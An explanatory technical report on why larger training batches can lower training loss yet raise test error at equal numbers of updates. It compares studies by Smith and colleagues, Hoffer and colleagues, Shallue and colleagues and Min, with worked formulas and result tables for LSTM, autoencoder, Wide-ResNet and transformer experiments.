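# Why larger batches can lower training loss yet raise test error at a fixed number of updates

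## Batch size, updates and passes over the data

A neural network learns through many small updates to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each update, the training program takes a batch of training examples, computes how the network's loss (its prediction error) on them depends on each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of that direction, so over the same number of updates, larger batches usually produce a lower loss on the training examples. On new examples, the results often improve up to some batch size and then get worse. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this in a recurrent language model, a network that reads text word by word and predicts the next word. They used 16,560 updates for every batch size.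 Increasing the batch from 64 text sequences to 256 lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 23.25 to 15.74 on the training text but raised it from 81.67 to 92.19 on the test text.

### Loss, error and the update rule

A loss function gives each example a non-negative number that is large when the network predicts badly. Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the network has weights $w$. The training loss is the average over all $N$ training examples:

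$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w)$$

The loss that matters in use is the loss on new data. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, define it as the expected loss on an example from the same source as the training set. Researchers can't compute this expectation exactly, so they estimate it on a test set of examples that no update uses. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, in the same units. Careful researchers also hold out a separate validation set for choosing settings. Smith and colleagues instead chose their learning rates on the test set, explaining that they wanted to compare batch sizes rather than achieve record scores. This probably makes all their test results look slightly too good, but it should not change the ranking much because they did it at every batch size.

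The gradient $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on example $i$ rises as that weight increases. With batch size $B$, the basic update rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t}\nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

One application of this rule is an update, or step. The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets how far the weights move. Because the rule divides by $B$, a larger batch does not in itself make the step longer. Most programs shuffle the training set, cut it into batches and work through them in order, so that every example comes up once before any comes up again. One such sweep is a pass, or epoch, which gives

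$$\text{passes} = \frac{B \times \text{updates}}{N}$$

Most of the experiments ahead add momentum, which keeps a decaying sum $v$ of past gradients and moves the weights along that sum. With $g_t$ for the batch gradient and $m$ for a momentum coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$v_{t+1} = m\,v_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon\, v_{t+1}$$

With momentum $m$ and learning rate $\epsilon$, a batch gradient $g$ moves the weights by $\epsilon g$ at once, by $\epsilon m g$ at the next update, by $\epsilon m^2 g$ at the one after, and so on, for a total of $\epsilon g/(1-m)$. The effective learning rate is therefore $\epsilon/(1-m)$. Smith and colleagues used $m = 0.9$, so each gradient eventually moved the weights ten times as far as it did in its first update.

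Smith and colleagues held the learning rate constant for the first half of each run, then halved it after every further twentieth of the run, so it ended about a thousand times smaller. When all batch sizes get the same number of updates, the halvings happen at the same updates for every batch size.

### Why the variance of the gradient falls as 1/B

Take one coordinate of the gradient, meaning the entry for a single weight. Let $G$ be its average over the whole training set, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance from one example to the next. The entry for example $i$ is then $G + e_i$, where $e_i$ averages zero. The batch gradient is

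$$\hat g = G + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} e_i$$

so on average it equals $G$, whatever the batch size. Its noise is the second term. If the program draws the examples independently, the variance of the sum is $B\sigma^2$, since the cross terms between different examples average to zero. The factor $1/B$ in front enters the variance squared:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B^2}\cdot B\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

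The noise in a batch's gradient has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across examples and $B$ is the batch size, so halving the noise takes a batch four times as large. Suppose that for some weight the true gradient is 1 and $\sigma$ is 8. With 16 examples the noise has standard deviation 2, and if it is Gaussian, about 31% of batches push the weight the wrong way. With 64 examples this happens in about 16% of batches, and with 256 in about 2%.

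The same holds for all the weights together. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, write the covariance matrix of the noise as $1/B$ times the covariance of the single-example gradients, so a larger batch shrinks the noise by the same factor in every direction. They also point out that the single-example covariance changes during training. If the network reaches zero training loss, every example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes at any batch size. The $1/B$ law therefore compares batch sizes at the same weights, and two runs that have reached different weights can differ in noise for other reasons too.

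Training programs usually draw each batch without repeating any example within it, which further reduces the noise. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the correction for a fixed dataset as a factor of $1 - B/N$. The variance is therefore zero when the batch is the whole training set, a limit that *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling* (2025) also derives. The correction is negligible for most batch sizes in use, but it matters for the largest batches in the image experiments by Smith and colleagues, who used up to 32,768 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. At that size $1 - B/N$ is about 0.34, so the noise variance is about a third of $\sigma^2/B$.

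Each update multiplies the gradient noise by the learning rate. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) therefore treats the variance of an update as proportional to $\epsilon^2/B$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. A larger learning rate can thus make up for the noise that a larger batch removes, as long as training stays stable. This is why the ratio of learning rate to batch size, called the temperature, matters so much in explanations based on noise.

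### Cross-entropy, perplexity and mean squared error

A language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word. Its cross-entropy loss on a text of $n$ words is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(\text{word}_t \mid \text{earlier words})$$

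Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A model with perplexity 80 is, on average, as uncertain as one that picks evenly among 80 words. Guessing evenly among all the words in a 10,000-word vocabulary has perplexity 10,000. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) reported a perplexity of 82.7 on the test text for the model that Smith and colleagues copied.

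A generalisation gap is easier to read in cross-entropy than in perplexity, because the size of a perplexity difference depends on the starting value. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 lowered the training cross-entropy from 3.15 to 2.76 but raised the test cross-entropy from 4.40 to 4.52. The gap widened from 1.26 to 1.77, mostly because the model fit the training text better. Perplexities are also comparable only between language models with the same vocabulary, because predicting fragments of words is a different task from predicting whole words.

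Image classifiers also train on cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Researchers usually judge them by test accuracy, the share of test images they label correctly, or by error rate, the share they label incorrectly. Training loss and test accuracy are on different scales, so the difference between them is meaningless, but one can still see whether both improve.

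An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Smith and colleagues trained one that compresses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 30 numbers. Its loss is the mean squared error, the squared difference between output and input, averaged over examples. Some authors also average over pixels while others sum over them, so absolute loss values are comparable only within one study.

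### Equal passes, equal updates and unlimited training

Smith and colleagues distinguish three training budgets for comparing batch sizes: the same number of passes over the data, the same number of updates, or as much training as each batch size needs to do its best. Which of two batch sizes does better can depend on the budget.

A result from the theory of convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate valleys) makes the difference between passes and updates easy to see. Shallue and colleagues quote a bound on how far above the minimum a fast form of batch gradient descent can be after $T$ updates. Up to a constant it is

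$$\frac{H}{T^2} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{TB}}$$

where $H$ limits the curvature of the loss and $K$ limits the size of the gradients. Fix the number of updates $T$, and a larger $B$ shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone, so the larger batch has the better guarantee. Fix the number of passes, which fixes the product $TB$, and the second term stays put. A batch four times as large now gets a quarter of the updates, and the first term grows sixteenfold. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is only a guide. When the batches come from a fixed training set it also concerns the training loss alone, and is silent on test error.

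Shallue and colleagues saw the same reversal in practice. They trained small convolutional networks on two sets of simple images, and transformers of two sizes on a set of 30 million sentences, trying 100 combinations of settings for each batch size. Larger batches reached lower validation error after the same number of updates, but smaller batches did after the same number of passes over the data. On the two image sets they could train until further training stopped helping, and there the differences between batch sizes were small enough that they might have been due to chance. They found no evidence that larger batches degrade performance on new data.

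Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from that, because both could hide any harm larger batches do by overfitting. For each run, they kept the best validation result at any point within the budget, so if a large batch fitted well early and overfitted later (its training loss kept falling while its error on new data rose), the later overfitting would not count against it. On the image sets, they also searched over label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, to keep overfitting out of the comparison.

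Training at each batch size for the same number of passes makes sense for someone paying for computation, because the number of examples processed is the same, but it is a poor test of whether noise helps a network generalise. Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent language model for 40 passes at each batch size. As batch size increased beyond 128, the model's perplexity rose on both the training and test text. In 40 passes, the model gets 16,560 updates at batch 64 but only 4,140 at batch 256. It may have done worse on the test text at the larger batch size simply because it had not finished learning the training text.

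In 2017, Hoffer and colleagues argued that the higher test error of large batches in image classification came from the small number of updates, not from batch size itself. They equalised the updates by replacing $e$ passes at a small batch $B_S$ with $(B_L/B_S)\,e$ passes at a large batch $B_L$. They also raised the learning rate for the large batch and changed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the batch, to use averages over small groups of fixed size. With all three changes, the gap in test error disappeared. Their largest batch was 4,096, so a gap could still appear at larger sizes.

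If a large-batch run and a small-batch run get the same number of updates, and the large-batch run ends with a lower training loss but a higher test error, under-training cannot explain the higher error. The learning rate still needs separate tuning at every batch size. Shallue and colleagues warn that tuning it at one batch size and scaling it by a rule of thumb for the rest favours the size at which it was tuned. For this reason, Smith and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates at each batch size. They also kept the groups for batch normalisation at 64 examples throughout.

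When training length is unlimited, each batch size can stop at its own best point. According to Hoffer and colleagues, an early study by Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving and still found that large batches did worse. Shallue and colleagues object that the study used the same learning rate for both of its batch sizes. In a better-tuned study, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained transformers repeatedly on a fixed billion tokens (words or fragments of words), choosing the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of passes separately for each batch size. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, batches of 64 sequences did best, after 20 passes, while batches of 512 peaked after 8. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, that is about 76,000 updates for the smaller batch and 3,800 for the larger. The smaller batch had more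 passes, twenty times as many updates and noisier gradients, and this comparison alone does not settle which of these helped.

### Passes in the Penn Treebank experiment

Equal updates have a side effect of their own, which a little arithmetic brings out. The Penn Treebank, the corpus behind the recurrent language model, is small by current standards. Zaremba and colleagues used a version with 929,000 training words, and they computed gradients over stretches of 35 words at a time. One example is therefore a sequence of 35 words, and the training set holds about 26,500 of them. At batch 64 one pass takes

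$$\frac{929{,}000}{64 \times 35} \approx 414 \text{ updates}$$

and 40 passes take $40 \times 414 = 16{,}560$, the number that Smith and colleagues gave to every batch size. The formula for passes then fixes how often each run went through the corpus.

| Batch size | Updates | Passes (approx.) | Words processed (millions) | Gradient variance at the same weights, relative to batch 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
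| 16 | 16,560 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 32 | 16,560 | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| 64 | 16,560 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| 128 | 16,560 | 80 | 74 | 1/2 |
| 256 | 16,560 | 160 | 148 | 1/4 |

The last column assumes that batches are random draws from the training set, which is only roughly true here. In Zaremba and colleagues' set-up, successive batches move through the corpus in order, and the model carries its memory over from one batch to the next. Successive batches therefore contain adjacent text, and Smith and colleagues note that the gradients from these batches are not independent.

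At batch 256 the model sees each sentence about 160 times, compared with 40 times at batch 64, and its gradient is less noisy. The extra repetition could raise test perplexity by giving the model more chances to memorise the text. The reduced noise could also raise it, if noise helps the model generalise. Comparing runs at a fixed number of updates cannot separate these effects, because batch size changes both. If there were so much text that no run completed a pass, a larger batch would still reduce the noise, but no sentence would be repeated.

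## What was measured at equal numbers of updates

By 2020 researchers had argued for several years about whether large batches hurt performance on new data. Doubters could point out that earlier experiments often gave the large batch too few updates or a badly tuned learning rate. Smith and colleagues addressed both objections by using equal numbers of updates and searching for the best learning rate separately at each batch size. As far as they knew, they were the first to see large batches do worse on test data under these conditions.

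### How the runs were set up

Every run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the basic update rule applied to random batches) with a momentum of 0.9 and the single halving schedule described above, which left only the starting learning rate to tune. At each batch size the researchers tried a grid of starting rates and repeated the training several times at each rate. They kept the best 12 of 15 runs for the main image experiments and the best 5 of 7 for the language model and the autoencoder. They then chose the rate with the best average test result and reported that average. For the image classifiers they also checked that the chosen rate was not at the edge of the grid, since a better rate might then have been just outside it.

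Tuning on the test set slightly inflates the results, and discarding bad runs also skews the comparison between batch sizes. Discarding helps most where runs vary most. In the main image experiment, that was at the two largest batches, where the kept runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 0.1 at the other batch sizes. So discarding runs, if anything, makes large batches look less harmful than they are. The training losses come from whichever learning rate did best on the test data, so another rate sometimes gave a lower training loss.

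The researchers chose the number of updates using earlier runs with equal numbers of passes over the data. In those runs, performance held steady up to some batch size and then fell. They gave every batch size roughly the number of updates that the largest batch size without a drop in performance had received. Much smaller batches therefore get fewer passes than the network would normally have and are under-trained, which makes the smallest batches look bad for a reason unrelated to generalisation.

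### The language model

The language model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with a gated memory) with two layers of 650 units, and it predicts whole words of the Penn Treebank. During training, dropout switches off a random half of the connections between layers at each update to discourage memorising. Every batch size got 16,560 updates. The table gives each perplexity and its natural logarithm, which is the average loss per word in nats. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

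| Batch size | Passes (approx.) | Training perplexity | Test perplexity | Training loss (nats per word) | Test loss (nats per word) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 35.85 | 88.06 | 3.58 | 4.48 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 20 | 28.99 | 82.50 | 3.37 | 4.41 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 40 | 23.25 | 81.67 | 3.15 | 4.40 | 1.26 |
| 128 | 80 | 21.16 | 86.04 | 3.05 | 4.45 | 1.40 |
| 256 | 160 | 15.74 | 92.19 | 2.76 | 4.52 | 1.77 |

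As batch size grows, test loss first falls and then rises. Going from 16 sequences to 64 lowers the training loss by 0.43 nats per word and the test loss by 0.08. Going from 64 to 256 lowers the training loss by another 0.39 but raises the test loss by 0.12. At batch 256, the model gives the correct next word of the test text about 11% less probability, on a geometric average, than at batch 64.

The rise in test perplexity from batch 64 to batch 256 is far too large to be chance. The averages differ by 10.5, while the kept runs at each size have a standard deviation of about 0.26. It is less certain which batch size gives the lowest test perplexity, since the results for 32 and 64 differ by less than one point.

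The generalisation gap widens with each increase in batch size, from 0.90 to 1.77 nats. Batch 16 has the smallest gap but the second-worst test loss of the five, because after 10 passes the model has not learned enough of the training text. Up to batch 64, better fitting lowers test loss by more than the widening gap raises it, but at larger batch sizes the widening gap has the greater effect and test loss rises.

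### The autoencoder

The effect is weak in the autoencoder. The network has layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units on either side of a narrow middle layer, with about 2.8 million weights, and trains for 156,250 updates on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The errors are mean squared errors, with standard deviations across the five kept runs.

| Batch size | Passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
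| 64 | 200 | 2.017 ± 0.003 | 2.91 ± 0.01 |
| 256 | 800 | 2.010 ± 0.005 | 2.95 ± 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 2.005 ± 0.011 | 2.96 ± 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 12,800 | 2.018 ± 0.008 | 2.98 ± 0.01 |

Increasing the batch size from 64 to 4,096, with 64 times as many passes over the digits, raised the test error by 0.07, or about 2.4%. This increase is small but probably real, since it is several standard deviations. The training error hardly changed. At its lowest it was 0.6% below its value at batch 64, and by batch 4,096 it had returned to that value. The autoencoder therefore only loosely fits the pattern described at the start of this report, in which larger batches lower training loss but raise test error. Most likely, the network fit its training digits about as closely as this set-up allows at every batch size, so larger batches could do little to lower the training error.

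The test error curve is not U-shaped here either, because the smallest batch, 64, has the lowest error. If smaller batches would eventually do worse, as in the language model, the minimum is at 64 or below, but the sweep did not test batches smaller than 64. Smith and colleagues say that noise seems to help much less in this network than in the other two.

### The image classifiers

The main image model is a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network whose layers are wider than usual and add their output to their input. The 16-layer version was trained on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates, which is 200 passes at batch size 1,024. The training program randomly padded, cropped and flipped the images, so the network rarely received exactly the same input twice, even over many passes. Test error here is the share of the 10,000 test images that the network mislabels.

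| Batch size | Passes | Training loss | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 6.5 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.171 | 5.8 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 5.5 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 5.1 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 5.3 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 5.4 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 7.5 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 10.1 |

The U-shaped test error curve has a wide, flat bottom and a steep right side. Between batches of 1,024 and 8,192, training loss falls more than sixfold while test error stays between 5.1% and 5.5%, but test error rises sharply at larger batches. At batch 16,384 it is 7.5%, compared with 5.1% at batch 2,048. That is about 240 more mistakes on the test images, although training loss is only a third as high. At the largest batch, training loss rises again, which surprised the researchers. It is still lower than at batch 2,048, yet test error is five points higher.

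To test whether the network at batch 16,384 had trained for too long, the researchers gave it fewer updates. It did no better on the test images.

The number of passes alone also cannot explain the drop in this network. In a separate experiment at batch 64, test accuracy levelled off after about 800 passes and did not fall as training was lengthened step by step to 6,400 passes. The run at batch 32,768 also makes 6,400 passes, but it ends five points below the best result in the table. The comparison is rough because the small batch got 512 times as many updates over those passes. Without batch normalisation, the same network at batch 64 started to lose accuracy after about 400 passes, so repeated passes can themselves lower accuracy.

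Smith and colleagues repeated the equal-update comparison without batch normalisation and with a larger, 28-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object instead of 10.

| Network and images | Batch normalisation | Updates | Best batch (passes) | Test error at best batch (%) | Largest batch (passes) | Test error at largest batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
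| 16 layers, CIFAR-10 | yes | 9,765 | 2,048 (400) | 5.1 | 32,768 (6,400) | 10.1 |
| 16 layers, CIFAR-10 | no | 156,250 | 128 (400) | 5.4 | 2,048 (6,400) | 7.0 |
| 28 layers, CIFAR-100 | yes | 9,765 | 2,048 (400) | 19.8 | 16,384 (3,200) | 27.8 |
| 28 layers, CIFAR-100 | no | 156,250 | 128 (400) | 20.6 | 2,048 (6,400) | 25.8 |

In all four rows, test error is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate batch size. Some rows show lower training loss with higher test error more clearly than others. In the third row, training loss is slightly higher at the largest batch (0.156) than at the batch with the lowest test error (0.132), so part of the jump in test error to 27.8% may come from poorer optimisation. The run at batch 8,192 is a better example, with a training loss of 0.045 and a test error of 21.9%. In the last row, training loss is close to zero at nearly every batch size and varies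 without a trend, while test error rises steadily from batch 128 onwards.

The best batch size gave 400 passes through the training data in every row, even though it was 2,048 images in two experiments and 128 in the others. The experiments with the smaller best batch size ran for sixteen times as many updates. The exact agreement must be partly luck, since the batch sizes go up in factors of two, the curves are flat near the bottom, and the two pairs of experiments also differ in whether they use batch normalisation. Still, it suggests that the batch size above which a network's test error starts to rise is not fixed, and probably depends on the number of updates.

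### Too few updates

Three years earlier, Hoffer and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that large batches have no inherent problem. They first measured how far an image classifier's weights moved from their starting values during the first phase of training, when the learning rate is high. The distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size.

Physicists know this pattern from a particle that wanders at random over a rough landscape. Suppose that to travel a distance $d$ the particle has to cross a barrier whose height grows as $d^{\alpha/2}$, for some constant $\alpha$ that describes the roughness. Random jostling takes a time exponential in the height of a barrier to get over it, so

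$$t \sim \exp\!\left(d^{\alpha/2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \sim (\log t)^{2/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ the distance grows as $\log t$, which matches the measurement. If good solutions lie far from the start, reaching them takes many updates, and large-batch training with the usual number of passes over the data makes too few. Hoffer and colleagues assumed, following Keskar and colleagues, that the good solutions are wide valleys of the loss. This part of their argument is informal, and their experiments don't depend on it.

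The experiments compared batches of 4,096 images with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide-ResNet). The table gives accuracy on held-out images, in per cent. The middle columns show the large batch trained for the usual number of passes over the data, first with no other change and then with a higher learning rate and batch normalisation over groups of 128 images. The last column adds enough passes to match the small batch's number of updates.

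| Network | Images | Small batch | Large batch, same passes | Large batch, same passes, two changes | Large batch, same updates, two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional (C1) | CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
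| Shallow convolutional (C3) | CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

With equal numbers of updates, the large batch does better than the small one in five of the six networks and slightly worse in the other. This is consistent with the results above. In the Wide-ResNet experiment of Smith and colleagues on CIFAR-10, batch 4,096 also does better than batch 256, with a test error of 5.3% against 6.5%. A researcher who tried only those two sizes would correctly conclude that the larger batch does no harm. Test error rises steeply at 16,384, which is four times the largest batch that Hoffer and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

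Their learning rate matters as well. They didn't search for the best one at each batch size. To keep the variance of an update, which they took to be proportional to $\epsilon^2/B$, the same for both batches, they set the large-batch rate $\epsilon_L$ from the small-batch rate $\epsilon_S$ by

$$\epsilon_L = \epsilon_S\sqrt{\frac{B_L}{B_S}}$$

where $B_L$ and $B_S$ are the two batch sizes. For a step from 128 to 4,096 this makes the learning rate 5.7 times as high and leaves the variance of each update as it was. The large-batch runs therefore never had the quieter updates that a large batch normally brings. By the other common measure of noise, the temperature, they had noise about 5.7 times weaker than the small-batch runs, so the rule restores the noise on one measure and not on the other.

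A good part of the reported gap came from cutting the number of updates. For ResNet-44, the large batch trails the small one by 6.7 points with the original settings and by 2.3 after the two changes, and it pulls ahead once it gets the same number of updates. We can't tell from this experiment what happens when a batch is so large that no usable learning rate makes up for the lost noise.

### Too little tuning

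Shallue and colleagues, the other main sceptics, ran by far the largest set of experiments in the dispute, training 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. For each batch size they retuned the learning rate, the momentum and, where they used one, the decay schedule. They mainly measured how many updates a network needed to first reach a chosen error on held-out data. In every case, doubling the batch size at first halved that number. Further increases reduced the number less and less, and past some size they had no effect, but they never raised it.

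They based their warning against rules of thumb for the learning rate on these searches. Some earlier studies had scaled the rate in proportion to the batch size, and Hoffer and colleagues had scaled it in proportion to its square root. Neither rule held across problems, and in some cases the best rate fell as the batch grew.

This is strong evidence that large batches don't always hurt, but weaker evidence against a rise in test error at very large batches. The measure misses any overfitting that comes later, as does Shallue and colleagues' practice of scoring each run at its best point. Some of the goals were also lenient. On CIFAR-10, the goal for a small network trained without data augmentation was 30% error, while the harm that Smith and colleagues found on the same photographs appears at error rates between 5% and 10%. When large batches failed to reach a goal, Shallue and colleagues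 sometimes searched again over a wider range of settings, which they acknowledge gave those batches an extra chance.

Overfitting had little chance to appear in the text experiments. The transformers trained on 30 million news sentences were still improving when the time budget ran out. A second text dataset had about 25.8 billion sentences. At 16,384 sentences per batch, one pass through it takes about 1.6 million updates, so hardly any sentence can have been repeated.

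### The ResNet-50 gap

ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, did show the disputed effect in that study. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. With batches larger than 16,384, it could not reach the goal of 25% validation error within the training budget without label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batches and made no visible difference at small ones. Training curves at batch size 65,536 confirmed that it worked by reducing overfitting.

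Shallue and colleagues found this encouraging. They accept that noise from small batches can act as a form of regularisation (anything that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training set), but argue that other forms can replace it. Before label smoothing, they had tried a stronger penalty on large weights and random Gaussian noise added to the gradients, and neither controlled the overfitting. The failure of Gaussian noise is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the noise explanation, because if losing noise causes the damage, adding it back should help. Hoffer and colleagues had more success with a different kind of noise. They multiplied each example's gradient by a random factor, which preserves the pattern of small-batch noise across the weights, and got results similar to those from a higher learning rate.

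In their reply, Smith and colleagues cite the ResNet-50 result to support their position. They accept that larger batches do better at equal updates, but only over the first part of the range, since test accuracy in their tables improves with batch size up to some point and then gets worse. The ResNet-50 result is less direct support than these tables because the training budget differed between batch sizes, so the comparison was not at equal updates. But the large-batch models were overfitting, so under-training can't explain why they needed help.

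Both groups found a case in which a very large batch overfits where a smaller one doesn't, so they agree on more than their abstracts suggest. They differ over what counts as a fair comparison. In these comparisons, Smith and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each batch size but held the momentum, the penalty on large weights and the dropout fixed. Shallue and colleagues recommend retuning all of these at each batch size. In their experiments the best momentum differed between batch sizes, though with no consistent pattern. The equal-update tables show that tuning the learning rate alone, under this schedule, doesn't flatten the rise in test error at large batch sizes, but they leave open whether stronger regularisation would.

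Some later work favours the view that other regularisation can replace the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 using the gradient over the whole training set, which has no batch noise. With explicit regularisation, they matched a strong small-batch baseline. Smith and colleagues lost five points of accuracy on the same dataset at their largest batch, but more tuning of the other settings would probably have avoided some of that loss.

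In its guide for people starting machine-learning projects, Google cites Shallue and colleagues and advises against using batch size to improve validation performance. It says any batch size should be able to reach the same final performance, provided that the optimiser settings are well tuned, there are enough training steps, and the regularisation is sufficient and well tuned. On this view, a network that overfits at large batches has too little regularisation for its batch size. That may well be right, but someone who raises the batch size and retunes only the learning rate will still get the worse test error.

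### Old networks and present ones

These experiments are good evidence that the effect exists. It appeared in a text model and several image classifiers, trained with different losses, and in most of them it was many times larger than the variation between runs. But the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current language model, or of the batch size where it would begin.

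The main reason is the amount of data. The LSTM has about 20 million weights if its vocabulary is 10,000 words, and its training text has 929,000 words, so it has about twenty weights per word. The largest transformer that Min trained on a fixed billion tokens has only one and a half weights per token, even though that set-up was deliberately short of data. A network with twenty weights per word can memorise a great deal, so anything that speeds up fitting is likely to raise its test loss quickly.

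All the equal-update runs passed over their training data more than once. In the tables from Smith and colleagues, the minimum is 10 passes, for the LSTM at batch 16, and the image classifiers made at least 50. Most language-model pretraining, as Min notes, assumes a single pass over a large text dataset. In that setting, a larger batch brings in more new text at equal updates, and researchers generally expect it to do better. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that language models train far from convergence, because anyone with enough computation to reach convergence would get a better result from a larger model trained on less data. If so, the right-hand side of the U lies outside the range in which most such models train.

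Transformers also use a different optimiser, usually Adam or a close relative, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square and uses them to scale each weight's step. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports that the usual practice of leaving the decay rates of these averages unchanged when the batch size changes can make training with small batches unstable. When the researchers kept the half-life of the squared-gradient average fixed, counted in tokens, training was stable down to a batch of one sequence. Tuning only the learning rate was a strict standard for comparing batch sizes with momentum SGD, but in a transformer it could make small batches look worse than they are.

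Smith and colleagues also say that their conclusions hold only for the networks and learning-rate schedule they used, and that with enough computation someone might design a schedule that does equally well without following the same pattern. Their results bear most directly on present models when the text runs out and training has to repeat it. Min has since found a U-shaped curve in that setting too, in transformers with far more data per weight than the LSTM had, and cites their work for the idea that weaker noise at large batches is part of the reason.

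## Small transformer language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Developers repeat training text because the supply of text grows far more slowly than the computation available to process it. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining (the main training run, on general text) grows about fourfold a year. At those rates, computation would grow about a thousandfold in five years, while text would grow by 16%.

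Good text is even scarcer. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that developers filter web text aggressively and deliberately reuse small curated collections. In mathematics, code and languages with little written material, a collection can contain far less text than the computers could process. They say training for several passes is already widespread.

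The first few repeats cost little. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained a model for $R$ passes over $U$ unique tokens, so that it processed $D = RU$ tokens in all. They then worked out how many fresh tokens, $U_{\text{eq}}$, a model of the same size would need in a single pass to reach the same loss on held-out text. The average value of a repeated token is

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

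which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. For a second pass $\eta$ was between 0.87 and 1.02. With about 20 training tokens per weight, it fell to one half after four or five passes. Repeats can also do harm: about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check against a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that single pass.

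### Studies that fixed the batch size

Most earlier work on this problem tuned other settings but not the batch size. Kim and colleagues used batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. They chose 64 after a test that made one pass over the text and used the same learning rate for every batch size. Smaller batches did better, and 64 was the smallest their hardware could practically handle. Smaller batches give more updates in a single pass, so the test may mainly have shown that the models trained with larger batches were under-trained.

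Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used batches of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens for all their models that predict the next token, and batches of 256 sequences for models that fill in masked tokens. Lovelace and colleagues used batches of 128 sequences of 512 tokens. The first batch of 128 holds 262,144 tokens and the second holds 65,536, equivalent to 64 and 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

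### The set-up of the batch-size sweep

Min varied the batch size directly, training three transformers with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights. The training pool was one billion tokens of heavily filtered web text, or about 244,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Min measured validation loss, in nats per token, on 100 million tokens from documents outside the pool.

The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. The same decay setting therefore shrinks the weights much less over a large-batch run with few updates than over a small-batch run with many, so Min tuned the weight decay and learning rate together for each batch size, using a grid of four learning rates and six decay strengths. Min lengthened training a few passes at a time, starting from the best settings so far and trying neighbouring learning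 rates and stronger decay, until the validation loss levelled off or rose. In every run the learning rate warmed up briefly, stayed constant, and fell over the last tenth of training.

The same validation text was used to choose the settings and to report the results, so all the reported losses are biased slightly low. The bias is probably tiny, because the validation text has 100 million tokens and the grid of settings is fairly small.

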